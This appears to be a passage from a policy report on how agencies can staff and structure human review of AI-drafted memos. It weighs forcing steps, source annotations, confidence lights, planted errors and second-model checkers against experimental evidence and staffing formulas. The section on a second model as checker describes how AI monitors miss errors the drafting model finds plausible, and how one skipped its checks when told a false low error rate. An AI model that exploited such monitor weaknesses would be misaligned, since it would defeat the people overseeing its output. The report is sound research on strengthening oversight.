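*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

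| | Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Picked the right ingredient, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| One of the three forcing steps | 27% | 57% |

The forcing steps recovered a little less than half of the accuracy people lost by following wrong advice. They didn't improve overall accuracy, probably because people also used the correct suggestions less. The three steps did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a 30-second wait. People tended to like and trust the AI more in the versions that led them to make more mistakes, so an agency shouldn't choose a method by asking its staff which they prefer.

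Forcing steps don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

A newer experiment is closer to memo writing. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision on a civic question. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

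With 30 minutes, people who started without the chatbot wrote better essays and remembered the documents better than people who had it from the start. With only 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. The extra 20 minutes greatly helped people who started without it but did little for the others. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so they couldn't tell which way of working had helped them.

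This is a problem for an office that has lost staff, because outlining before reading the draft seems to take time it lacks. A reviewer with 10 minutes might do better to start with the draft. But the participants were writing essays, not reviewing them, and the task required no special knowledge. An engineer who already knows about brakes could write a useful outline faster than someone new to the subject.

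Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's opinion adds little time when the AI is usually right. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 physicians diagnosed cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who answered first, and then saw where the AI agreed and disagreed, took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's opinion first. They scored 82 percent, compared with 85 percent, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test that mattered most for treatment, the physicians who saw the AI first did about 9 points better. The trial had no planted errors, so the physicians had little bad advice to resist.

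An agency might try to automate the method by having the drafting tool ask the reviewer questions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o. Three of the five contained planted errors. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions before deciding whether the draft was ready. This group accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than people who got a different kind of question, but not significantly fewer than people who got no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, its odds of judging a draft correctly were less than half those of the group with no questions. The abstract nevertheless describes the questions about assumptions as the most effective at reducing overreliance.

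Questions about the model's plan also keep the reviewer thinking within that plan. For Memo A, she would be asked what monthly inspection assumes and might never think of quarterly inspection. An outline fails in a similar way if she has already seen the draft's conclusion. The simplest safeguard is for the office to send her the question and the file a day before the draft.

### Following each claim to its source

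The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a procedure called independent referencing. Beside each statement of fact in its draft report, the audit team notes which document in its files supports it. An experienced auditor who did not work on the audit then uses the notes to check that the facts, figures and dates match the documents, that the evidence is strong enough for the findings, and that the conclusions follow from it. The team has to respond to each problem she writes down before the report goes out.

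The case for referencing comes from long practice rather than experiments, but there is some evidence for why it should work. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations stopped people from accepting wrong AI answers only when checking the explanation took less effort than doing the task. Annotations make checking easier. If a reviewer needs three minutes to open a document at the right page and read the passage, a memo with 40 claims takes two hours. If she has to find each document first, the review could take all day.

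The drafting tool can write the annotations, quoting the exact passage it relied on, and a simple program can confirm that the passage is in the source. The reviewer still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. Because the tool may write a sentence first and then find a passage to fit it, the official who prompted it should find the sources herself for the few claims the decision depends on.

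Reviewers may also catch more errors when a draft breaks its reasoning into steps. In an experiment with 101 radiologists, described in the trade article *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a model's diagnoses helped most when it explained them step by step. The radiologists were more likely to follow wrong advice when the model gave a list of possible diagnoses instead. A reviewer can test each step of an argument, but with a list she mostly just picks an option. For statistical work, *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people found an AI's analysis easier to check when the tool split it into smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit.

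Tracing misses whatever the draft leaves out, so Memo A would pass. The GAO partly avoids this problem by choosing an experienced referencer and asking her to judge the reasoning too. An office that copies the annotations but gives the job to its newest employee gets a good check of the facts but a weak check of everything else.

### Telling the reviewer how much to trust the draft

The drafting tool can show a reviewer where to look, so that she doesn't have to check everything equally. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of them with planted errors.

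Half of the physicians also saw two cues. An accuracy anchor showed how often ChatGPT had been right on standard medical tests, and a coloured light for each recommendation reflected the average of three models' ratings of their confidence in it. According to the trial's registry entry, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's test accuracy, green if it was 100 percent, and orange in between.

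The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to large. If the cues helped only on the three faulty cases, the gain on those was about 15 points. Because every physician in the treatment group got both cues, the trial can't show whether the anchor or the light produced the gain. The researchers also wrote the errors into the recommendations, and other models may spot such errors more easily than the mistakes a model makes on its own.

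The cues take a reviewer a few seconds to read, less time than any other method takes. But the agency needs something to base them on. ChatGPT has a score on medical tests because those tests have right answers, and no equivalent exists for policy memos. An agency could measure the error rate itself by checking a sample of past drafts. A reviewer would then read, for example, "In our last check, 10 of 100 citations did not support the claim."

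The method fails when reviewers assume that green claims need no checking. Suppose a draft has 100 claims, 5 of them wrong, and the tool marks 4 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones red, and the rest green. The reviewer checks the 14 red claims and catches 4 of the 5 errors. The fifth is among the 86 green claims, and she is now less likely to find it than she would be without the tool. It is also likely to be the error that the models rated most plausible.

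### Arguing both sides

A reviewer can also ask the model to argue against its own draft. *Confirmation bias* reports two studies that tested whether this kind of structured help improves people's judgement of AI answers.

In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a model, which they knew was usually but not always right, and which was right on three of the four. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for each of the two possible answers.

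Seeing both arguments had no clear effect on overall accuracy, which was 73 percent with them and 69 percent without. The model alone would have scored 75 percent. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments did better, and in general they moved less towards the model's answer. The researchers had not planned the comparison on wrong answers, so it is weaker evidence. But if the benefit holds up, the method suits a reviewer whose main job is to catch the occasional bad draft. A £6 bonus for good questioning made no difference.

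In the second study, people had more time and could use the web. The 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

The lists of questions didn't help. People with them got 73 percent right and people without them 74 percent, and among the first 67 participants, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. Experts who looked at the lists thought only about 40 percent of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

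More worryingly for reviewers, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, when they could earn $15 for each correct answer. The researchers suggest that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any part of the explanation. A reviewer who traces a memo's claims and confirms 38 of 40 could easily make the same mistake and feel that its recommendation is sound. She should therefore record her judgement of the recommendation separately from her count of correct claims.

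Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73 percent, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90 and 88 percent, better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two did worse than nearly everyone. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the result fits the idea that seeing the answer first hurts good reviewers and helps weak ones.

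For a memo, the reviewer would ask the model to make the best case for each option in the file. These arguments would take a few minutes to produce and perhaps 10 to read. They would have shown her the dollar cost that Memo A left out, but they would have covered quarterly inspection only if she or the model had thought to include it as an option.

### Planting errors

Airport security uses software called threat image projection to deal with the problem that people stop looking when there is rarely anything to find. The software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener flags it, she gets a message that it was a test, and if she lets the bag through, she gets a message showing what she missed. Screeners therefore see many more threats than passengers carry, and supervisors get a catch rate for each screener. The design matches the one remedy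 that worked in the visual search experiments.

In an agency, someone outside the review would insert a few mistakes into a copy of a real draft and keep a list of them. The reviewer would work as usual, knowing that some drafts contain planted errors but not which ones. The person who planted them would then tell her what she missed and remove the planted errors before the draft moves on.

Planted errors also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain after review. Suppose a reviewer finds 6 of 10 planted errors and 3 real ones. If she finds real errors at the same 60 percent rate, the draft had about 5, and about 2 remain. With only 10 planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 31 to 83 percent. With 50, collected over several months, the range would be about 46 to 72 percent.

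The estimate depends on which errors the office plants. Wrong dates are easy to insert and easy to find, so an office that plants mainly wrong dates will overestimate its reviewers. Only someone who understands brakes can write a convincing faulty inference about them, and that is probably the person the office can least spare.

Planting errors doesn't guarantee that people will catch real ones either. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got fake weapons and explosives past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although the airports had for years added fake threats to X-ray images of bags. The testers carried some of the items on their bodies, where practice with those images doesn't help. Likewise, a reviewer who gets good at finding planted errors in a memo's text may be no better at noticing omissions, unless the office sometimes plants those too by deleting an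 option.

### A second model as checker

An agency can use another model to review the draft before a person does. This takes almost no staff time beyond checking false alarms, and the model doesn't get tired. The value of this review depends on whether it finds errors that the person would miss.

In the earlier example, the reviewer catches 9 of 10 invented citations and 3 of 10 faulty inferences, leaving 8 errors. Suppose a second model catches every invented citation and 1 in 10 of the faulty inferences, or 55 percent of all the errors. Together, the two leave about 6 errors, rather than the 4 or so they would leave if their misses were unrelated, because both are better at catching invented citations than faulty inferences. The model would help more if it caught faulty inferences that the reviewer couldn't judge. But a model that drafts a faulty inference because it is plausible will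 often fail to flag the same inference when used as a checker.

The experiments give this worry some support. *Confirmation bias* describes an automatic checker, built after the second study, that split GPT-4's answers into separate facts, searched the web for each and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reach a verdict. It did no better than asking a model the question directly. The paper also cites research in which models often failed to show that a subtly wrong computer program was wrong, even when they could write a correct one from scratch. The AI reviewer that passed 86 percent of the slanted statistical reports is another example.

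The physicians' coloured lights are the best evidence in favour, because they came from three models and the physicians who saw them did better. One of the three, GPT-5.1, had also made the recommendations, so it was checking its own output. The other two came from other companies.

A checker can also lose its independence by seeing the draft. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but they saw signs in the transcripts that it had not. An agency could avoid this by giving the second model only the question and the file, and asking it to list the options and evidence a memo should include. The reviewer, or a program, would then compare that list with the draft. This protects the model's independence, as committing to an answer first protects a person's, and no other way of using a second model is likely to turn up quarterly inspection.

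Reviewers may also relax when the second model reports no problems, which could partly explain why human review declined at the software company as automated review spread.

### Choosing which documents people read

All of these methods work better on fewer documents, so an office with too few reviewers has to decide which drafts get a careful reading. Before anyone drafts a document, the official who requests it can say how many people the decision will affect, how hard it would be to reverse, and whether anyone outside the agency will check it. Drafts with serious consequences and no outside check would get an outline, a full trace and an expert reviewer. The rest would get the automatic checks, and reviewers would read a random sample.

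The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) shows how sorting can go wrong. Its inspector general examined two general-purpose chat tools that VA medical staff were using, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. TechTarget's *OIG found limited coordination, oversight of VA's genAI tools* reports that the department had not classed the tools as high-impact under the White House's 2025 rules, and that its AI leaders compared them to a search engine. But 79 of the 135 prompts that staff shared with the inspectors were clinical, including 56 for drafting notes on patients. Staff chose what to share, so the figures don't show how common clinical use was overall.

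The department seems to have sorted by tool, although the risk depended on how people used it. Copilot is harmless for rewording an invitation but risky for summarising a patient's medication. The same applies to a policy office, where a routine table of freight statistics can become important a year later if someone uses it to justify a rule. Staff should therefore sort a document again whenever it gets a new use.

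The random sample is meant to find documents sorted into the wrong pile. If 10 percent of the drafts in a large low-priority pile needed a careful reading, a sample of 5 would miss all of them 59 percent of the time, and a sample of 22 would miss them about 10 percent of the time. According to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*, the VA had no way to identify which records staff had made with AI, so it could not have drawn such a sample.

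### Three places that manage with fewer readings

The strongest evidence that an organisation can cut human reading without losing quality comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to that system or to one in which an AI first scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. These radiologists could see the AI's score and, for the riskier images, its marks on suspicious areas.

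Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings and found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the final results, which *The Lancet* published in January 2026, also include interval cancers, the ones that doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that the AI system was not meaningfully worse. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5 percent of the women without cancer in both groups.

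The trial used one AI system at a few sites in southern Sweden. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the AI mostly took the place of a second reader. This limits what agencies can learn from the trial, because an office with only one reviewer for each memo has no second reader to replace.

The UK government's Consult tool has removed more of the reading. Officials normally read every public reply to a proposal and sort the replies by theme. With Consult, a language model suggests themes, officials correct the list, and the model assigns each reply to a theme. Its first live test was a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, with about 2,000 replies. Officials also reviewed every reply themselves and agreed with the tool on most of them. The disagreements made almost no difference to the ranking of the themes. If officials saw the tool's choice before making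 their own, some of the agreement would be automation bias.

The government later used Consult on more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry. By its account, the tool took about two hours and experts spent 22 hours on checks. The checks averaged about 1.6 seconds per reply, so the experts must have checked a sample or the themes rather than each reply. That is reasonable for learning what most people think, because a few misfiled replies won't change the ranking of themes, but less so if one reply contains a fact that should change the policy, such as a haulier's explanation of why monthly inspection is impossible in winter.

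The US Congressional Research Service writes neutral summaries of bills for the public website Congress.gov. Members introduce well over 10,000 bills in each two-year Congress, more than its analysts can promptly summarise. The service has been developing AI models that draft the summaries for its analysts to check. This is weaker evidence than MASAI, because there was no trial with a comparison group working without AI. But checking is practical here because everything the summary should contain is in the bill. An analyst can find an omission by reading that one document, which is rarely possible with a policy memo.

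### What these tasks have that most memos lack

A fourth example is a VA tool that uses veterans' records to fill in forms about their exposure to toxic substances. Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026) gives the department's own figures of 98.12 percent accuracy and 54,581 hours saved on more than 181,000 forms, or about 18 minutes per form. If the accuracy figure counts whole forms, about 3,400 were wrong, though staff may have corrected them.

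| Task | What shows the right answer | Measured error rate | What the AI has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Biopsies, and cancers that appear later | Yes, against two radiologists | Score one image for one disease |
| Consult | Officials' own sorting | Yes, on one consultation | Assign a reply to a theme |
| Bill summaries | The text of the bill | Possible, by comparing the two | Describe one document |
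| VA exposure forms | The veteran's records | Yes, by the VA's account | Fill in set fields |
| Policy memo | Often nothing, or only events years later | Rarely | Weigh evidence, options and law |

Having a known right answer matters most, because without one an agency can't measure how often its reviewers or its tool are wrong. If the Department of Transportation chooses monthly inspection, it will eventually learn how many crashes happen under that rule, but not how many would have happened under quarterly inspection. It therefore can't count bad recommendations the way the Swedish programme counts interval cancers.

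A measured error rate also stays useful for longer when the task is narrow. Next month's mammograms resemble last month's, so a tool that did well in the trial will probably keep doing well until the equipment, the patients or the software changes. An agency that checks a model's memo on brakes learns little about how the same model will handle a memo on airport noise.

An office can still find narrow tasks inside its memos. Someone can check whether a source exists, whether a total is right and whether a sentence matches the passage it cites, so the office can measure how often the tool gets these wrong. If the rate is low, it can use software and occasional sampling for them, as Consult's users do. Reviewers would then have more time for the choice of options and the reasoning, which can't be checked against a known answer. For those, writing an outline before reading the draft is the most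 promising of the seven methods, provided that the reviewer has enough time and knowledge to write a good one.

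## How many reviewers does a given number of memos need?

All seven methods take staff time, so an office that adopts them still has to work out how many people it needs. No tested ratio of reviewers to memos has been found. The closest guidance is *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents. It recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk, and tracking how many planted errors reviewers catch. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should add reviewers, pause less important agents or slow the system down. The framework doesn't give a figure for the limit.

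*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal when reviewers persistently receive more material than they can handle, and that the remedy is to limit how much reaches them. In academic publishing, one of its examples, about one in 20 papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented, and peer reviewers had let them through. A conference can't control how many papers people submit, but an agency decides how many memos to commission, so it can set a limit more easily. It first has to estimate how many memos its staff can handle.

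### Staff for 400 memos a month

Suppose an office produces V memos a month, each of which takes T hours to write by hand, and each person has H hours a month for the work. Without AI, the office needs V × T / H people. With AI drafts, someone spends t hours reviewing each draft. A share w of the drafts are usable after review, and a person writes the rest again from scratch. The average memo then takes t + (1 − w) × T hours, so:

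staff = V × (t + (1 − w) × T) / H

All the values in this table are assumptions.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| V, memos a month | 400 |
| T, hours to write one by hand | 20 |
| t, hours to review one AI draft | 6 |
| w, share of drafts usable after review | 70% |
| H, hours per person per month for this work | 100 |

Writing by hand takes 400 × 20 / 100 = 80 people. With AI, the average memo takes 6 hours of review plus 30 percent of 20 hours for rewriting, or 12 hours, so the office needs 48 people. It could cut 40 percent of the staff and produce as many memos as before.

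If output doubles, the office needs 96 people, which is more than it had before AI. If it kept only 48, they would have an average of 6 hours for each memo. Rewriting the failed drafts would take all of that time, leaving none to find out which drafts had failed.

These totals cover only the people who write memos or turn AI drafts into memos the office can take responsibility for. Neither total includes the lawyers and budget officers who clear memos later, as they did before AI. The formula also assumes that a failed draft is worthless. If a reviewer could repair one in half the time it takes to write a memo, the office would need 36 people instead of 48.

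### Errors left after review

The staffing formula doesn't show how good the memos are. For that, let e be the number of serious errors in an average draft and h the share that nobody in the office can see, such as an omitted option that no reviewer knows about. Of the errors that someone could see, each reviewer catches a share c. If k reviewers work independently, then:

errors left per memo = e × (h + (1 − h) × (1 − c)^k)

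Suppose a draft has 2 serious errors, no reviewer can see 20 percent of them, and each reviewer catches 60 percent of the others. On average, 0.4 errors are invisible and 1.6 are visible. One reviewer misses 40 percent of the visible errors, or 0.64, so 1.04 errors remain in total. A second reviewer reduces the total to 0.66. More reviewers of the same kind could never reduce it below 0.4.

If the agency cuts the office to 40 people instead of 48, they have 10 hours for each memo. They still spend 6 of those hours rewriting failed drafts, so review falls from 6 hours to 4. Less time probably lowers the catch rate, as the patent examiners' record suggests. If the catch rate drops to 45 percent, 1.28 errors remain in each memo, or 512 a month across the office, compared with 416 with 48 people.

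If the 40 people instead kept the 6-hour review, they would produce 333 memos, and about 347 errors would remain each month. The office would give up one memo in six and avoid about a third of the errors, which is a strong argument for the kind of limit *Flow-by-Flow* proposes.

The formula overstates the benefit of additional reviewers because it treats their misses as unrelated. Two colleagues with the same training tend to miss the same things, and a reviewer who has read a colleague's comments isn't independent. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which audits US military contractors, has a strict standard for independence. According to its *Independent Reference Review*, the auditor who checks a report must not have worked on it or be directly supervised by the person in charge of it. A small policy office may have nobody who meets both conditions.

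### How long a real review takes

The best available measurement of t comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI models on tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations had based on their own jobs. On the 220 tasks with reported times, a professional took an average of 404 minutes to do the task, and another took 109 minutes to assess the result, or 27 percent as long. At that ratio, reviewing a 20-hour memo would take 5.4 hours, close to the assumed 6.

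The match is less reassuring than it looks. The professionals reported their own completion times, although other experts checked them. Another table in the paper gives the average completion time as about 9.5 hours, which would put assessment at 19 percent of that time and reduce the 5.4 hours to 3.8. The assessors also ranked two or more finished documents without knowing who had made them. They had more to read than someone reviewing one memo, but they didn't have to find every error or take responsibility for the result.

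Software inspection suggests a longer review. Engineers inspecting code first read it alone, then go through it together in a meeting. *Inspection rate*, a University of Washington lecture slide, recommends 125 statements an hour for reading alone and 90 to 125 an hour in the meeting, and says that 500 statements can take 40 person-hours. Course slides from the University of Maryland (2010) give 20 person-hours for 300 to 350 lines, not counting setup or repairs.

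A ten-page memo might have 200 sentences. If each needed as much attention as a line of code, a team would spend 11 to 16 person-hours reviewing it. The comparison is rough because many sentences in a memo contain little to check, while others require the reviewer to open a study. The figures are also rules of thumb for students rather than results of a trial.

Audit referencing is closer to memo review, but published hours for it are hard to find. GAO's *The Rigorous Process for Producing Fact Based Information* (2019) outlines the procedure but doesn't give the time it takes. In the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Quality Assurance Report* (2012), most of the project leaders who answered a survey called the office's referencing process effective and efficient, but the opinions of people whose reports went through the process don't help to estimate t. The only figure available is the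 previous section's assumption that a reviewer needs 3 minutes for each of 40 annotated claims, or 2 hours in total.

The table shows how many people the office would need with each estimate, if everything else stayed the same.

| Basis for review time | Hours per memo | Staff for 400 memos |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing 40 annotated claims (assumed) | 2 | 32 |
| Assessment times from Patwardhan and colleagues | 5.4 | 46 |
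| Inspection, University of Maryland | 11 to 13 | 70 to 77 |
| Inspection, University of Washington | 16 | 88 |

The estimates differ so much partly because they describe different jobs. Tracing checks whether the facts match their sources but does little to test the reasoning. An inspection involves several people, so its hours already include the time of the additional reviewers in the error formula. An agency that wants its memos inspected as closely as engineers once inspected code would save little or nothing by having a model write them.

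### What counts as a usable draft

The share of usable drafts depends on the model and on what the office counts as usable. In Patwardhan and colleagues' comparisons, experts preferred GPT-5's work to the human professional's 39 percent of the time. If the office rewrote the other 61 percent of its drafts, it would need 73 people, slightly fewer than the 80 who wrote by hand.

That standard is demanding, since a draft can be worse than an expert's and still be good enough. The researchers asked other experts to look again at the tasks GPT-5 had lost. These experts rated about 29 percent of its drafts as bad or catastrophic, and their most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human version. If only bad or catastrophic drafts count as failures, at most 18 percent of all GPT-5's drafts were unusable, and the office would need about 38 people instead of 73.

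A manager under pressure to cut staff has a reason to choose the looser standard. But the experts rated about 3 percent of the failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. An office that produces 400 memos a month could have up to 7 such failures.

Newer models do much better. A 2026 poster on *GDPval* reports that the top model won or tied about 74 percent of comparisons with professionals. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports 84.9 percent for that model. With 85 percent of drafts usable, the office would need 36 people. These later results don't include new review times.

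The scores probably overstate how many policy memos would be usable. The test covers five government occupations, including compliance officers and social workers, but not policy analysts. Its prompts spell out the whole task, and GPT-5 did worse when it got shorter prompts and had to work out the context itself. Models also won most often on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and less often as the tasks got longer, so they would probably do worse on a 20-hour memo.

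A more direct approach is to time experts who use AI. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) did this for the same 220 tasks, with one group of professionals working alone and another using recent Claude models. After weighting for the size of each occupation and sector, the professionals with AI took about 23 percent less time. Their time includes prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting, so this figure replaces both t and w. It would reduce the 80 writers to 62, a much smaller saving than the 40 percent in the worked example.

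The two groups were different people, which may explain some of the gap. The professionals with AI also seem to have done better work. An AI system called GLM 5.2 matched or beat their documents only about half as often as it did those of professionals working alone. But another model judged the documents, and it may have been biased toward text written with a model's help. If the difference in quality is real, the professionals used some of the time they saved to improve their work, and an agency that took all the savings as staff cuts would lose that improvement.

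### More reviewers or easier checking

The error formula treats the catch rate as a fixed number, although it depends on time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper by an independent researcher, borrows a curve from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden targets:

c = 1 − exp(−t / κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an existing error. A reviewer finds fewer errors in each additional hour because they have already found some of them. If 6 hours gives a catch rate of 60 percent, κ is about 6.5 hours, and the curve predicts 46 percent for a 4-hour review, close to the 45 percent assumed for the 40-person office.

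An office doesn't gain by splitting one review between two similar people. On the same curve, a reviewer with 3 hours misses about 63 percent of the visible errors. If two such reviewers work independently, 63 percent of 63 percent, or about 40 percent, of the errors get past both, the same share that one reviewer would miss in 6 hours. In practice the two would do slightly worse, because each has to read the memo before checking anything. The office does gain if the two have different expertise, as an engineer and a lawyer would, because together they can see errors that either one alone could not.

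Making errors easier to find can improve review as much as hiring more reviewers. Suppose the drafting tool annotates every claim with its source, and reviewers find errors twice as fast. The catch rate for a 6-hour review rises from 60 to 84 percent, leaving an average of 0.66 errors in each memo. Adding a second 6-hour reviewer would achieve the same result, but the office would need 72 people instead of 48. The gain from annotations would be smaller in practice, because they help much less when a memo omits an option.

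Nobody seems to have tested the curve on people reviewing memos. Lijo tested it on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked one-page briefs containing nine figures from company filings. The reviewer caught 32 percent of the planted errors when allowed to look up one figure in the filings, 48 percent when allowed three, and all of them when allowed nine. The curve fitted these results slightly better than a straight line did, which is modest support from a single model.

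A c of 60 percent may be optimistic for people. In the mammogram study, even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. That study limited what the readers could consult, so an official with 6 hours and access to the files might do better.

The experiment with the AI reviewer suggests caution about counting an AI toward k. When the prompt gave the error rate as 3 percent of drafts, although the true rate was 30 percent, the AI looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures remained in 22.5 percent of the briefs. When the prompt gave the true rate, no wrong figures remained. Telling the AI to treat the 3 percent as unverified made little difference. An agency that adds an AI checker should therefore not tell it how reliable the drafting model is unless the agency has measured this recently. But the AI corrected the figure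 every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, so it may be a good check on numbers if the agency requires it to look up all of them.

Lijo also found no errors other than the planted ones in 140 briefs by a smaller Claude model. The assumed 2 serious errors per draft is probably much too high for memos that only copy figures from known documents. No comparable count exists to replace that assumption for memos that weigh options and evidence.

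### Which input matters most

Each row of the table changes one thing in the worked example.

| Change | Staff needed | Errors left per memo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 1.04 |
| Output doubles | 96 | 1.04 |
| Only 39% of drafts are usable | 73 | 1.04 |
| 85% of drafts are usable | 36 | 1.04 |
| Each person has 80 hours a month, not 100 | 60 | 1.04 |
| A second 6-hour reviewer reads every memo | 72 | 0.66 |
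| Review falls to 4 hours and the catch rate to 45% | 40 | 1.28 |
| Drafts contain half as many errors | 48 | 0.52 |
| Nobody can see 40% of the errors, not 20% | 48 | 1.28 |

The number of memos affects staffing most, and the agency controls it. Of the quantities it has to estimate, the share of usable drafts has the widest plausible range, and an office can measure it easily by recording what happens to each draft for a month or two. Even if every draft were usable, 6 hours of review for each of 400 memos would take 24 people, so better drafts alone could not reduce staffing below that.

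A manager could most easily overlook the last row. Suppose the office replaces its only brake engineer with a generalist, and the share of errors that nobody can see doubles. The number of staff stays the same and each memo still gets 6 hours of review, but the memos are as bad as if the office had cut every review by a third. The doubling is a guess, but a plan that counts only people and hours would miss the effect whatever its size.

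An office also has to plan with the average hours per memo, not the hours a typical memo takes. In one table from Patwardhan and colleagues, tasks took 9.5 hours on average, but half took 5 hours or less and a few took far longer. An office that planned for 5 hours would hire about half as many people as it needed.

### When review costs more than writing

AI drafting saves time only if the review time, t, is less than the time the usable drafts save, w × T. In the worked example, w × T is 14 hours, so there is time for one 6-hour review or two. A third would bring the total to 18 hours, and the office would need 96 people to do what 80 did by hand.

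Patwardhan and colleagues found a case of this with GPT-4o, which beat the professional only 12.5 percent of the time. Reviewing its work and redoing the failures would have taken about 15 percent longer than doing every task by hand. Asking the model to try again until it succeeded would have taken more than twice as long as working by hand, because someone has to review each new attempt. With GPT-5, review and rework would have taken about 11 percent less time than working by hand. They calculated these results from average times and did not time people working this way.

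METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, timed 16 experienced software developers on 246 tasks in early 2025 and found that they took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that the developers' total hours rose by 24 percent, which is the better figure for planning staff. METR's follow-up in late 2025 found that returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, though there were only nine of them and METR warned that the sample might be skewed. The tools had improved in the meantime, so an office that measured w and t last year should measure them again.

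### Routine and high-stakes memos

Skipping an hour of review is worthwhile if the errors it lets through take less than an hour to deal with. Lijo calls the point where the two times are equal the break-even defect cost. He calculates that in the consultants' brand case, GPT-4 was worth using only if a wrong recommendation would take less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time to catch and undo.

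Cutting the office from 48 to 40 people saves 2 hours per memo and lets through 0.24 more errors. The cut is therefore worthwhile only if avoiding a serious error is worth less than about 8 hours of work. A second reviewer takes 6 hours and removes 0.38 errors, so adding one is worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth more than about 16 hours. For a third reviewer, the threshold is 39 hours.

Correcting a table of freight statistics might take an hour or two, so even a second reviewer would be a waste of time. A faulty inference that leads a court to strike down a rule could easily create hundreds of hours of legal and technical work, which would justify a third reviewer and probably a fourth. Staff hours don't measure harm to the public. If a wrong memo about brakes could lead to deaths, the agency should base the number of reviewers on that risk.

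The average memo in the worked example can hide two very different kinds. Suppose that 350 of the 400 are routine and 50 are high-stakes, with these invented figures:

| | Routine | High-stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Memos a month | 350 | 50 |
| Hours to write one by hand | 16 | 48 |
| Hours for one review | 3 | 15 |
| Share of drafts usable | 80% | 40% |
| Hours per memo with AI and one reviewer | 6.2 | 43.8 |
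| Hours per memo with AI and two reviewers | 9.2 | 58.8 |

Writing all the memos by hand still takes 80 people, 56 for the routine memos and 24 for the high-stakes ones. With AI drafts and one reviewer, the routine memos need only 22 people. The high-stakes memos also need 22, only 2 fewer than by hand. With a second reviewer they need 29, so the office would do better to have its experts write them. It could still use a model to find documents and check figures.

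With that arrangement, the office has 46 people, about the same as the 48 in the original example. But more than half are experts writing 50 memos, and the rest review 350 drafts. An agency that cut 40 percent of every team would keep too many people for the routine memos and too few for the most important ones.

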